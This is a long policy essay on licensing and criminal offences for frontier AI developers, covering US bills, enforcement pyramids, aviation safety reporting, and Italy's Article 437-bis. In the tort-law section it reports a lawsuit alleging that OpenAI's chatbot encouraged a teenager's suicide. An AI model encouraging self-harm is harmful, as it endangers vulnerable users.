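A regulator has little power over a developer that doesn't want its permission. It can't suspend a licence the developer never had, and a shell company with rented chips may have no assets to pay a fine. Other developers might keep operating after losing a licence, or lie to get one. Licensing laws therefore usually include criminal offences. The American statutes on nuclear power and medicines both do, but they differ in how much fault a conviction requires.

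| | Atomic Energy Act | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Offence | Making, possessing or using a reactor except as a licence allows | Shipping an unapproved new drug across state lines |
| Mental element | Wilfulness | None for the basic offence; intent to defraud or mislead for the more serious one |
| Maximum prison term | 10 years, or life if the offender meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | 1 year, or 3 years for the more serious offence or a repeat conviction |

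The drug statute lets prosecutors convict people without proving fault, but it limits the sentence to a year. The nuclear statute allows much longer sentences but requires a wilful violation, which generally means that the accused knew the conduct was unlawful. The nuclear approach is the better model for AI. Training a frontier model is so expensive that few developers could plausibly say they had never heard of the licence. A wilfulness requirement would still protect a developer that made an honest mistake about whether its model was covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan show how easily a developer could make that mistake under a computing threshold. It might not know, for instance, whether to count computation used for a failed training run or to generate artificial training data.

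Prosecutors would only have to prove that the accused developed a covered model without a licence and knew that the law required one. They would not have to show that the model was dangerous, so the offence could also catch a careful AI developer who, like the chemist Rhea, never applied for a permit. This is a reason to reserve long sentences for developers who also ignored signs of danger.

### The enforcement pyramid

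In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed combining these powers in a pyramid of measures, with the mildest and most common at the bottom. Officials start by trying to persuade a company to comply. If it refuses, they move up to a warning, then a civil penalty, then prosecution, and finally suspension and withdrawal of the licence. If the company starts to cooperate, they move back down.

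The table places measures for frontier AI on their pyramid, from bottom to top.

| Level | Example for a frontier developer |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | Officials explain why a test for biological weapons is too easy |
| Warning | A letter gives the company two weeks to improve how it isolates agents |
| Civil penalty | The company pays for failing to follow its published safety framework |
| Prosecution | Prosecutors charge the company with defying an order to stop a test |
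| Suspension | The company may not train or release new models until it fixes the problem |
| Withdrawal | The company may no longer develop frontier models |

A company listens more carefully to the advice at the bottom of the pyramid when it knows that the sanctions at the top could follow. The measures in the middle are just as important, because a regulator whose only power is to close a company will hardly ever use it, and the company knows this. This view fits the evidence that combinations of measures are the best deterrent to corporate crime.

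The enforcement pyramid works best when early breaches are small and officials get a second chance to respond. Frontier AI may not meet either condition, because a first breach might release something that nobody can take back. Braithwaite has since described starting at the bottom of the pyramid, with persuasion, as a presumption that strong reasons can override. A regulator that catches a developer secretly training a prohibited system should start with something stronger than persuasion.

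### Federal charters and unofficial licences

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, includes a licensing system. After a pause in advanced development, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence (Stan, 2026, *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*). The requirement would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. Advanced systems would also need federal approval before deployment, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). That is twice the ordinary maximum for running an unlicensed reactor.

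Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed a broader charter in October. *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2026) compares it to a bank charter combined with the testing the government requires for nuclear materials. Every AI company would need one, and the terms would cover surveillance, workers' rights and market power as well as safety. Companies that broke the terms could be forced to close. This breadth weakens the charter as a safety measure, because officials may hesitate to close a company over a labour dispute, and each time they hesitate, the threat of closure becomes less believable.

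A bipartisan alternative, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to register and undergo annual audits by government-licensed verifiers, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes bills. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would not need prior approval, however, so a company could still deploy a model before any official had examined it.

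The Trump administration has arguably started licensing models without a statute. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary programme for reviewing frontier models and stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing. Just Security pointed out that the president could not have imposed licensing without authority from Congress. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models. Bullock (2026) explains in *Congress Should Do Something* that the controls formally barred only foreign nationals from using the company's Fable 5 model, but in practice Anthropic had to withdraw it from the public. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that officials had approved a broad launch.

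The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, says in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these events amount to licensing. It concedes that the controls on Anthropic may have been legitimate, but warns that a president could secretly use such power to reward friends and punish enemies. The White House finished its review framework in August, but Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported in October that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that even the administration did not seem to know what a company had to do to get approval.

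This episode is a poor test of licensing by statute because it lacked most of the steps described above. The government could refuse permission, but applicants had no published standard to meet and no clear way to appeal. The episode does suggest that licensing can happen without a licensing law, because officials who are worried enough about a model will find some power to stop it.

### Certification by private bodies

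*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary alternative. A government commission would license several private bodies, which would each set safety standards and audit developers once a year. A developer that met the standards would receive a certificate protecting it from tort claims over harm that users caused by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The certificate would also not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, so Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI.

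Developers could choose their certifier, so they would be tempted to pick the most lenient. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would end the protection of all its clients. A careful company would therefore avoid a certifier with careless clients. But there are so few frontier developers that a certifier might depend on one or two of them for its income. Officials might also hesitate to remove protection from a company that had done nothing wrong. Bullock sees a similar danger in an Illinois law under which AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, and he favours federal rules on conflicts of interest.

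A larger problem is that the scheme is least attractive to the developers who most need oversight. If the start-up worth $30 million has a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, its expected loss from the resulting lawsuits is at most $3,000. Smaller, more likely harms would add to that, but an annual audit may still cost the start-up more than it expects to lose in lawsuits. A mandatory licence would avoid this problem because developers could not choose whether to take part.

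Ball joined OpenAI after publishing the proposal, and OpenAI would benefit from the protection it offers, but that is no reason to dismiss the argument. Private bodies might well hire experts and revise standards faster than an agency. But Leicht worries in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'* that the government's own ability to oversee AI could wither.

### Objections to licensing

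Large companies often adapt to a regulator and then use it against smaller rivals. They can afford lawyers to prepare a safety case, and the agency may hire its experts from them. Ayres and Braithwaite suggested giving public-interest groups access to the regulator's information and a place in its negotiations, so that someone would notice if the regulator made a deal that was too favourable to a company. In a related proposal, Jayapal's framework would give unions and public-interest representatives seats on company boards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Exempting small developers also helps, unless their models are as dangerous as those of large companies.

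Delay hurts developers and can also harm the public. Ball, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), argues that developers earn back their costs in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of waiting leaves them less time to do so. In the earlier example, each week of delay leads to about six deaths and testing prevents 50 expected deaths, so a review that takes longer than about nine weeks causes more deaths than it prevents. If the risk were ten times higher, the limit would be about 87 weeks. A statute could guard against this by setting a deadline for the review. American drug companies, for example, may begin human trials 30 days after filing their plans unless the regulator objects.

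The hardest objection to licensing is that safety tests are weak. Ball and Ramakrishnan stress that researchers disagree about how to measure dangerous properties, and that these are hardest to detect during training, when they are likely to emerge. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers cannot be sure what will happen after a release. A regulator that demands proof of safety may therefore have to refuse everyone, while one that accepts weak tests may lead the public to trust a certificate that means little. The best reply is to license companies partly on things inspectors can check, such as security, containment and how staff respond to alarms, and to let new models reach users in stages. Weak tests would also make criminal law less effective, since they would usually lead to acquittals.

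Open models, which anyone can download and run, don't fit well into a licensing system because their developers can't monitor what users do, and withdrawing a licence doesn't recall the copies people have already downloaded. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risk, but that this could change, and suggested separate standards for them. A regulator could reasonably require stronger evidence before an irreversible release and leave less capable open models alone. But an American licensing requirement would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model online, so a strict rule might mainly change who makes the open models that Americans use.

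### When losing a licence is worse than a conviction

For a company that makes its money by selling access to its models, suspension can be far more costly than a criminal fine. A month's suspension would cost the developer with a turnover of $20 billion more than $1.6 billion in sales. The largest fine in the earlier example, $600 million, equals about 11 days of its sales. An American company convicted of a felony often faces a maximum fine of $500,000, or about 13 minutes of this developer's sales, although courts can impose up to twice the gain or loss from the crime.

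A conviction can also destroy a company by taking away a permission it needs. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had to stop auditing public companies after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002, and the business collapsed. Clients had been leaving since the indictment, so the lost permission was not the only cause. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

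The threat of losing a licence deters some developers less than others. A large technology company can rely on income from its other products while its AI licence is suspended. The founders of a small company can start another, unless the law also bars them personally. An executive with a large fortune may fear five years in prison much more than losing the business.

Regulators may also hesitate to switch off a model that hospitals and banks use every day. They can license the running of existing models separately from the training of new ones, and suspend only the training licence. Customers could then keep using the existing models while the company fell behind its rivals. The suspension would also constrain a chief executive who would pay any fine to build the first superhuman system, because the company could not lawfully train it. If the company trained it in secret anyway, the regulator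 would have no training licence left to take away, and the remaining threat would be prison.

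## Can such crimes be proved, and would prosecuting them reduce safety?

A threat of prison deters developers only if prosecutors could carry it out, and it can reduce safety if it makes careful people afraid to look for problems. In *The Limits of the Criminal Sanction* (1968), Packer asked what a rational lawmaker who "stops, looks, and listens" would want to know before legislating. Several of the answers concern enforcement: punishing the conduct should not discourage useful activity, officials should be able to enforce the law even-handedly, and the cases should not severely strain the police and courts. The encyclopedia article *Criminalization and Decriminalization* adds the chances that anyone besides the participants will notice the offence, that someone will report it, and that a jury will convict.

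For unsafe AI development, these considerations amount to a checklist:

- developers can tell what the law forbids;
- outsiders can find out when someone breaks it;
- prosecutors can prove the act and the guilty state of mind;
- officials enforce it equally against the government's friends and its critics;
- the side effects, especially on testing and reporting, are tolerable.

Legislators have little incentive to work through such a list. Jareborg observes that creating a new crime adds no obvious immediate cost to the budget, which is one reason legislatures often turn to criminal law first.

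### A definition that developers can follow

Under the constitutional guarantee of due process, American courts strike down a criminal law as "void for vagueness" if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it is so loose that police and prosecutors can decide for themselves whom to charge. In *City of Chicago v. Morales* (1999), the Supreme Court rejected an ordinance that let police order people to move on if they were standing around "with no apparent purpose" near a suspected gang member.

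*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is closer to the AI problem. A federal law lengthened the sentences of gun offenders who had three earlier convictions for violent felonies, including any crime that involved a "serious potential risk of physical injury". The Court found that phrase too vague because judges had to imagine a typical version of the earlier crime and guess how risky it was. But it did not cast doubt on laws under which a jury decides whether a defendant's actual conduct created a substantial risk.

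A court might therefore uphold an offence of "deploying a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe", but it would still be a bad offence. Jurors know from experience what reckless driving looks like. Nobody has comparable experience of reckless model releases, and two competent safety teams could disagree about whether the same model poses such a risk.

Drafters can avoid most of this trouble by prohibiting something people can check, such as deploying a covered model without completing a test the regulator has published. Requiring knowledge also helps, since the Supreme Court has said a mental element can make a law less vague. But published tests go out of date, and companies learn to pass them. An order addressed to one company, like the British stop notice, avoids both problems because it can describe the particular danger.

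### How a breach comes to light

A skipped test has no obvious victim, so nobody complains to the police. *Criminalization and Decriminalization* describes how police come to rely on informers, decoys and surveillance when they enforce laws against offences that nobody reports. AI regulators have better options, at least for companies that operate openly, because an inspector can establish a breach by finding a model in use with no record of the required test. Internal deployment is harder to police, because the inspector first has to learn that the model exists.

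Employees are usually the first to know about a breach. California's SB 53 protects staff who assess catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. But these employees may own shares that would lose value after an investigation. They may also have helped with the release, and anyone who could be charged for the same breach has a strong reason to stay silent.

Incident reports are a third source, but the current reporting rules have gaps. Slabe cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the new state AI laws arguably did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face breach. Victims may also choose not to pursue the matter. Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing, which Slabe considers a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry.

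Private lawsuits can also expose what happened inside a company. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) discusses a case brought by the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide. The family alleges that OpenAI's chatbot encouraged him and that the company had compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly and the model passed. Prosecutors could follow up on allegations like these, but only after someone has died.

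Each stage from detection to verdict reduces the chance of a conviction. If half of all breaches come to light, prosecutors bring charges in half of those cases, and juries convict in half of the trials, one breach in eight ends in a conviction. With so few frontier developers, years could pass between cases. Slabe expects convictions to be rare and accepts this because the aim is to change how companies behave. That is reasonable if inspectors can see that companies are running the tests. If everyone knows that companies skip them and nobody is charged, developers will mostly learn to ignore the law.

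### Records and experts

AI companies produce detailed records. Testing software writes logs, staff discuss results in messages, and someone approves each release. An American company cannot withhold these records by invoking the right against self-incrimination, which protects only individuals. But it might not keep them, so a testing statute should require developers to store test logs for several years. A missing log would then be a breach in itself, and prosecutors would not have to build a case solely on the absence of records.

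Prosecutors would also have to explain the records to a jury. Ramakrishnan doubts that the opacity of AI models is much of an obstacle. Courts judge a car manufacturer by looking at its policies, decisions and accident rates, and they judge human mistakes without explaining the human brain. In a trial about a skipped test, the jury would similarly need to understand the company's decision but not the model's inner workings.

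Finding experts to testify may be harder. Former employees of frontier companies founded many of the leading independent evaluators and largely staff them. Ramakrishnan suspects that many of these former employees still have shares in their old companies and friends there. The evaluators also depend on the companies' voluntary cooperation for access to models, and academics have reasons to stay on good terms with the industry. In civil cases, Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from a model's egregious behaviour without expert testimony. Prosecutors cannot count on doing without experts, because they must prove every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt, and the defence can afford excellent experts.

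Government scientists are the obvious alternative. The United States and Britain both have institutes that test frontier models, and their staff could testify without worrying about the effect on a company's share price. They would be even more useful if they had a legal right to access the models.

### Cause and state of mind

Proof becomes much harder if the offence requires harm, because prosecutors would have to show that the harm happened because the company did not run the test. Suppose the test had an 80 per cent chance of revealing the danger, and the company had a 75 per cent chance of fixing it once revealed. Testing would then have had a 60 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.75) of preventing the harm, which is enough for a victim to win a civil case but far too little for a conviction.

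Civil courts often make it easier for victims to prove causation. Ramakrishnan describes *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which an appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and such an accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. Criminal courts are stricter. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a user of several drugs had died, and experts could not say that he would have lived without the heroin the defendant had sold him. The Supreme Court held that the longer sentence for causing a death did not apply. Prosecutors would face the same difficulty if an attacker had consulted three AI models. An offence of deploying a model without the test avoids this difficulty because prosecutors would not have to prove that the model caused the harm.

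The choice of offence also determines how hard the mental element is to prove. A signed approval form can show that an executive knew the test was missing, but not what they understood about the model's dangers. Inferring a company's state of mind from what its AI agents did is harder still. Slabe notes that this inference would require a pattern of conduct, and that METR has described how complex and expensive such an investigation would be. Slabe would instead make the company prove that its precautions were reasonable. Prosecutors would then win cases more easily, but careful companies that kept poor records might be convicted.

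### Developers who move abroad

A criminal law usually covers conduct within a country's territory, and sometimes conduct abroad that has effects at home. A developer could train a model in another country, skip the test there and serve customers at home over the internet. The EU's AI Act deals with this by covering developers that place models on the European market, wherever they are based. A criminal law could likewise cover anyone who offers an untested model to the country's residents. A company that stayed abroad and used the model only internally would be much harder to reach.

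Prosecutors may be unable to arrest the people responsible if they live abroad. Most extradition treaties apply only to conduct that is a crime in both countries. If the United States imprisoned people for skipping a safety test and the country where they lived only fined them, that country could refuse to extradite them. Deception is a crime almost everywhere, so prosecutors would have a better chance of extraditing an executive who had falsified a test result.

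Moving is expensive for a frontier developer, which needs data centres, electricity, advanced chips and hundreds of specialists. Few would move to avoid a two-week test, but a ban on a whole type of AI system would give them a much stronger reason to leave. The laws of a single American state are the easiest to escape, because a company can move from California to Texas without losing its customers or its access to chips. But moving gets a company out of a state's law only if that law depends on where the company operates, not where it sells.

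### Why fear can make companies look away

Companies already have commercial reasons not to investigate their own products, since bad findings can damage their reputations. Ramakrishnan argues that lawsuits give them more reason not to. A company that tests its product can cite its diligence in court, but the results may also help a victim prove what caused an injury, and can lead to punitive damages if they show that the company knew of the danger. A narrowly self-interested company may therefore prefer not to investigate.

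This is especially worrying for AI, because society depends on developers to discover many of the risks. Regulators can demand tests from other manufacturers, but AI developers have faced much weaker requirements. The incentive can also affect how a company releases a model. If customers use a model through the company's own service, the company may be able to tell from its logs who used it for an attack. If the company publishes the model for anyone to download, victims may never be able to prove which model the attacker used, even though releasing it this way carries a greater risk of misuse. In a 2024 newspaper article, Ramakrishnan had recommended building on tort law instead of rushing into detailed regulation, but the 2026 article concludes that liability alone is inadequate and in some respects perverse.

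Criminal law could discourage people from keeping written safety records even more than civil liability does. Shareholders pay civil damages, but the people who write the test reports could go to prison. Lawyers would advise them to put less in writing, because an internal memo that now leads to a repair might become the prosecution's main evidence.

Whether this happens depends on what the offence punishes. If the crime is knowingly endangering the public, a developer that never tests has less to fear from prosecutors, and Ramakrishnan's argument applies fully. If it is deploying without a required test, not knowing the risks is no defence, and a completed test report is the company's best one. Such a law could still discourage voluntary research, because a company might run the required test and then cancel a more thorough one whose results could be used against it.

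### What happened in aviation

Aviation regulators have dealt with this problem for decades, because they want pilots and air traffic controllers to report mistakes before the mistakes cause crashes. Denmark changed its law in 2001 to make reporting compulsory, forbid the authorities to disclose reports, and bar prosecutions based on what people reported, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

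The protection had limits. GAIN Working Group E, a group of aviation safety specialists, explains that people had to report within 72 hours and that the immunity did not cover accidents, deliberate sabotage or negligence due to substance abuse. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) says the immunity also excluded gross negligence. People who failed to report an incident could be fined, and breaching the promise of confidentiality became an offence.

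| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All Danish air traffic control reports | 15 in the previous year | 980 in the first year |
| Danish reports of aircraft flying too close together | 15 in the previous year | 40–50 in the first year |
| Danish pilots' reports | Not stated | Up by more than 75% |
| Dutch controllers' reports, after a prosecution | Not stated | Down by half |

The jump from 15 to 980 is misleading, because the new total included many minor events and technical faults that nobody had collected before. Reports of aircraft flying too close together, a fairer comparison, roughly tripled. The increase also lasted. Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*, gives an average of about 3,700 reports a year from all parts of Danish aviation.

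It is hard to say how much of this was due to the immunity, because Denmark introduced the duty to report and the confidentiality at the same time. Christensen, a director at the Danish regulator, describes an earlier episode that suggests publicity mattered a lot. In 1997 the regulator had to disclose the contents of reports under the freedom of information act, and by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level.

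The Dutch case is more direct evidence about prosecution. In 2000 the authorities prosecuted three air traffic controllers over a 1998 runway incident at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. According to FlightGlobal, the Dutch air traffic agency said that controllers' reports then halved, although an official at Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, had not seen a similar fall across Europe. The journalist Moxon reported Eurocontrol's warning that such prosecutions create a "don't get caught" culture. Houtman (2009), a former aviation police officer, conducted 57 interviews for a master's thesis, *What Is the Relationship Between the Increased Use of the Penal Code*, and found that tougher prosecution reduced the willingness to report "in some fields". This evidence is suggestive, but none of it separates the effect of prosecution from other changes at the time.

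More reports are useful only if someone acts on them. In Denmark, analysts noticed many reports of aircraft or vehicles entering runways when they should not have, and traced most of the problem to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout. After a safety campaign, such incidents in private aviation fell from a peak of 52 a year to 9 in 2006, according to Christensen.

### What AI regulators can borrow

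Frontier AI differs from aviation in two ways. First, a company that skips a test has usually chosen to do so, whereas an air traffic controller who misjudges a distance has made an honest mistake. Second, Denmark had more than 6,000 licence holders and could publish statistics without identifying anyone, but there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which company an anonymous report described. Regulators could still hide the name of the engineer who wrote the report, which is the more important protection because engineers notice problems first.

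An AI offence that covered ordinary negligence would probably discourage people from reporting safety problems. New Zealand's aviation regulator believed its own law had this effect. According to GAIN Working Group E, the regulator tried to keep information from safety reports out of law enforcement unless someone had been reckless. But the statute also punished carelessness, and the regulator believed this made people hesitate to report. It wanted the law changed so that only recklessness or worse would be a crime.

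To see how the possible remedies work, suppose an executive recklessly approves a release without checking whether the test was finished, and learns a week later that it was not. The offence carries five years in prison. If the executive stays silent, the chance of conviction is 20 per cent, so the expected sentence is one year. If the executive reports the problem and prosecutors can use the report, the chance rises to 60 per cent. If they cannot use it and must rely on other evidence, the chance is 10 per cent. A separate crime of concealment would add five years for an executive who stayed silent and was caught.

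| Law | Expected sentence for silence | Expected sentence for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| No special rules | 1 year | 3 years |
| Concealment is a separate crime | 2 years | 3 years |
| Prosecutors cannot use the report | 1 year | 6 months |
| Both rules | 2 years | 6 months |

With these numbers, making concealment a crime persuades the executive to report only if the chance of being caught is above 30 per cent. Protecting the report works even when detection is poor, and combining the two rules works best. Because nobody can conceal a danger they never discovered, a concealment offence alone would also reward companies for not looking, so it needs a duty to test alongside it.

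Full immunity for anyone who reports promptly would go too far. In the earlier example, a company gained $8 million by launching two weeks early. With full immunity, it could skip the test, launch, confess within 72 hours and keep the money. The law should require such a company to suspend the model and give up its gains, and people who knowingly broke the rule should get at most a shorter sentence. Full protection makes sense for people who made honest mistakes and for junior staff who reveal what their managers did, provided they report honestly. Alaska Airlines' reporting policy, which GAIN Working Group E reprints, allowed the company to discipline employees who reported late or left out important details.

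Ramakrishnan suggests making developers pay extra damages or penalties if they injure someone after failing to investigate or disclose harm. Executives might also become personally liable for catastrophic harm if they had not hired independent investigators. Ramakrishnan doubts that even these rules would outweigh the incentive to avoid discovering harm, and wants independent experts or officials to have the legal power to check developers' work before anything goes wrong. Prosecutors would then depend less on what frightened employees chose to write down.

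### Selective and political prosecution

A law that covers only a few famous companies gives prosecutors unusual power over each of them. *Criminalization and Decriminalization* warns that officials can demand favours in exchange for not enforcing a law. They might ask an AI developer for access to a powerful model, or for silence about a government policy. Officials could just as easily abuse their power by ignoring violations, since an administration that relies on one company's models for defence work may prefer not to look at its test records.

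American courts offer little protection against selective prosecution. Under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), a defendant must show that prosecutors spared others in a similar position and acted from a discriminatory motive. With so few frontier developers, there may be no other company in a similar position.

Many of the officials interested in these cases also need votes. Slabe reports that in August 2026 Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI under consumer protection laws, after 15 states had demanded records and tighter controls. These inquiries may be well justified, but state attorneys general often run for higher office, and pursuing a well-known AI company can help them politically. A statute could reduce the risk of politically motivated prosecutions by requiring an expert regulator to refer each case, with written reasons, before it is prosecuted. It could also require the regulator to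 publish its reasons when it finds a serious breach but does not refer it. A clearly defined offence helps too, because it is harder to accuse a company of skipping a test when its log shows that it ran the test.

President Trump's May 2025 executive order on overcriminalization contains some similar safeguards. It says criminal prosecution is most appropriate for people who know what a regulation requires and choose not to comply, causing or risking substantial public harm. Before referring a case to prosecutors, agencies should consider the harm or risk, what the accused stood to gain, whether they had specialized knowledge, and whether they knew the conduct was unlawful. A frontier developer that knowingly skipped a test for biological weapons would meet all of these criteria.

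Many agencies published their guidance on referrals in the summer of 2025. They had until May 2026 to give the White House budget office a list of the regulatory crimes they enforce, with the penalty and required state of mind for each. The order has no expiry date, but a later president could revoke it, and it does not bind Congress. It covers crimes that consist of breaking a federal regulation, so it would apply if Congress made it a crime to break an agency's testing rules, but not if Congress wrote the whole offence into a statute. It also exempts the enforcement of laws related to national security, and an administration could easily argue that this exemption covers frontier AI.

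## Should deploying an untested frontier model be a crime?

The answer depends on what prosecutors would have to prove. In the running example, a company deploys a frontier model without the required test for biological weapons. A legislature could make deploying without the test a crime in itself. It could also require proof that the executives knew of signs of danger, or that the release actually endangered people. The table gives the elements of these three offences.

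| | Untested release | Reckless release | Endangerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Deploying a covered model | Deploying a covered model | Deploying a covered model |
| Circumstance | A required test is incomplete | There are signs of a serious danger that nobody has tested for | The developer omitted a necessary precaution |
| Result | None | None | The omission puts people in actual danger |
| State of mind | Knowledge that the test is incomplete | Recklessness about the danger | Recklessness, or at least gross negligence |
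| Main evidence | The test log and the signed approval | Warnings that reached the executive | Later tests of the model, and records of who had access |

An executive who approves the release knowing that nobody has run the test is guilty only of untested release. If the executive also read a memo from a staff biologist reporting that an early version corrected a mistake in instructions for growing a dangerous virus, and went ahead anyway, the executive is also guilty of reckless release. It becomes endangerment only if the finished model can guide an amateur through the process and people who want that help can use it.

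### Skipping the test

Releasing an untested model is an abstract offence, like driving over the alcohol limit, so it passes the harm test only if the testing rule prevents enough harm across all the releases it covers. On the earlier figures, the rule is worth having if the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, but not if it is 1 in a million. Prosecutors could easily prove the offence by comparing the release date with the test log.

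This offence would be the easiest for prosecutors to prove, but it does worse on the other two tests. Its offenders least deserve prison, because an executive who has seen no warning and has good reason to think the model is safe deserves some blame for breaking the rule, but hardly years in prison. And a large enough fine should persuade most companies not to skip testing to save two weeks.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would penalise this conduct with fines but no prison term. Developers of advanced AI systems would have to join a new Department of Energy testing programme and hand over what the energy secretary asked for, which might include the model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Nobody could deploy such a system without meeting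 these duties. The fine for a breach would be at least $1 million a day, whatever the developer knew or intended. The bill does not specify whether this fine is civil or criminal. Under *Hudson*, judges would first ask which Congress meant, so the drafters should state this in the bill.

A company that launched two weeks early to gain $8 million, and then joined the programme, would owe at least $14 million. A fine of $14 million would deter the company only if the chance of paying it were above 57 per cent. But a public launch is hard to hide, and the department would know who had joined, so the real chance should be higher. A company that stayed out for a year would owe at least $365 million. If a fine like this would deter companies, the last-resort principle counts strongly against prison for the same breach.

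The bill would require developers to take part in testing, but their models wouldn't have to pass. The department would give each developer a formal report on the risks it found, and the developer could then release the model however alarming the report was. Arguably, the developer could even release the model while the tests were still running. The report would at least be excellent evidence of what the developer knew about the risks.

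### Ignoring signs of danger

Reckless release passes the harm test more easily because the warning raises the estimated risk of disaster. If the biologist's memo raises a reasonable estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, skipping the test adds 500 expected deaths instead of 50, while the two-week delay still adds about 12. The executive also clearly deserves blame for releasing the model despite having a specific reason to think it might help kill people and an inexpensive way to find out.

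The argument for using criminal law as a last resort is also stronger here. Shareholders pay a company's fine, so fining the company condemns the executive only indirectly. A fine is also least likely to deter an executive who ignores such a memo to win a race with enormous stakes.

Proof is the main difficulty. Prosecutors must show that the executive read the memo, understood it and had no good reason to take the risk. The executive might answer that the same biologist had sent ten similar memos about earlier models that all proved harmless, and a jury could reasonably acquit. Executives could also arrange not to receive such memos. The law therefore also needs a duty to test, but a civil penalty could enforce that duty.

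Many American states already have an offence of reckless endangerment. The *Model Penal Code* version covers anyone who recklessly does something that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury", and the maximum sentence is a year in prison. Prosecutors might try to use such a law against an AI developer today. A new offence would mainly allow a longer sentence and remove the doubt about whether releasing a model counts as reckless endangerment.

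### Putting people in actual danger

Endangerment does best on the harm test, since prosecutors have to show that people were in danger. It also passes the wrongfulness test if the accused was reckless, and few people would think a civil penalty enough for someone who recklessly put a city at risk.

But it is the hardest of the three to prove, because prosecutors would have to show both that the released model was dangerous and that the missing test would have led to a repair. The 60 per cent chance of a repair in the earlier example would not be enough.

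Endangerment also makes guilt depend on luck. Two executives could read the same memos and skip the same tests, yet only the one whose model turned out to be dangerous would be guilty. Criminal law often lets luck affect the sentence, as when it punishes murder more severely than attempted murder, but here luck would decide whether there was a crime at all.

### Italy's Article 437-bis

Italy has nonetheless chosen an endangerment offence. The government gave final approval on 4 August 2026 to a decree adding Article 437-bis to the criminal code. The official gazette published it on 15 September as Legislative Decree 160 of 2026, and it has been in force since 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026).

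Article 24 of Law 132, the Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), gave the government the authority to write the offence. The government explained the limits of that authority in a report attached to the draft decree, the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026). Parliament had allowed punishment only where there was a concrete danger, and had expressly allowed a negligent form of the offence. So the government could not have used this authority to make skipping a test a crime by itself.

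People who design, train, produce, market or professionally use "high-risk" AI systems commit the offence if they fail to adopt technical measures suited to preventing malfunctions or alterations, or if they omit the necessary human oversight. *Intelligenza artificiale* (Rinaldini, 2026), an article in an Italian criminal law journal, emphasizes that either failure is a crime only if it causes a concrete danger to life, safety or the security of the state. Before final approval, the government added a separate rule for professional users who intentionally omit human oversight. Tampering with a high-risk system is a further offence, which the government meant for outsiders who have no lawful control of the system.

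The prison terms changed between the draft and the final decree.

| What the conduct endangers | Omission, draft | Omission, final | Tampering, draft | Tampering, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person's life or safety | 1–5 years | 1–5 years | 2–6 years | 2–6 years |
| The safety of the public | 2–8 years | 1–5 years | 3–10 years | 2–6 years |
| The security of the state | 2–8 years | 2–8 years | 3–10 years | 3–10 years |

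Domani's *Ecco nuovo reato in materia di “addestramento” dei sistemi di Ia* likewise reports a sentence of one to five years for an omission that endangers the public. The maximum is the same whether the omission endangers a whole city or a single patient, which is odd if the offence exists mainly to prevent catastrophe.

Prosecutors must prove intent or gross negligence. In the draft, gross negligence reduced the sentence by between a sixth and a third, so a five-year maximum would fall to between three years and four months and four years and two months. The government borrowed the idea from Italian law on medical errors because it did not want to criminalize every departure from technical standards that change quickly. In *AI*, a commentary on the draft in the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, Piva expects judges to consider how new the system was and what testing it had been through. Rinaldini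 worries that judges might read gross negligence so broadly that the offence becomes strict liability in practice.

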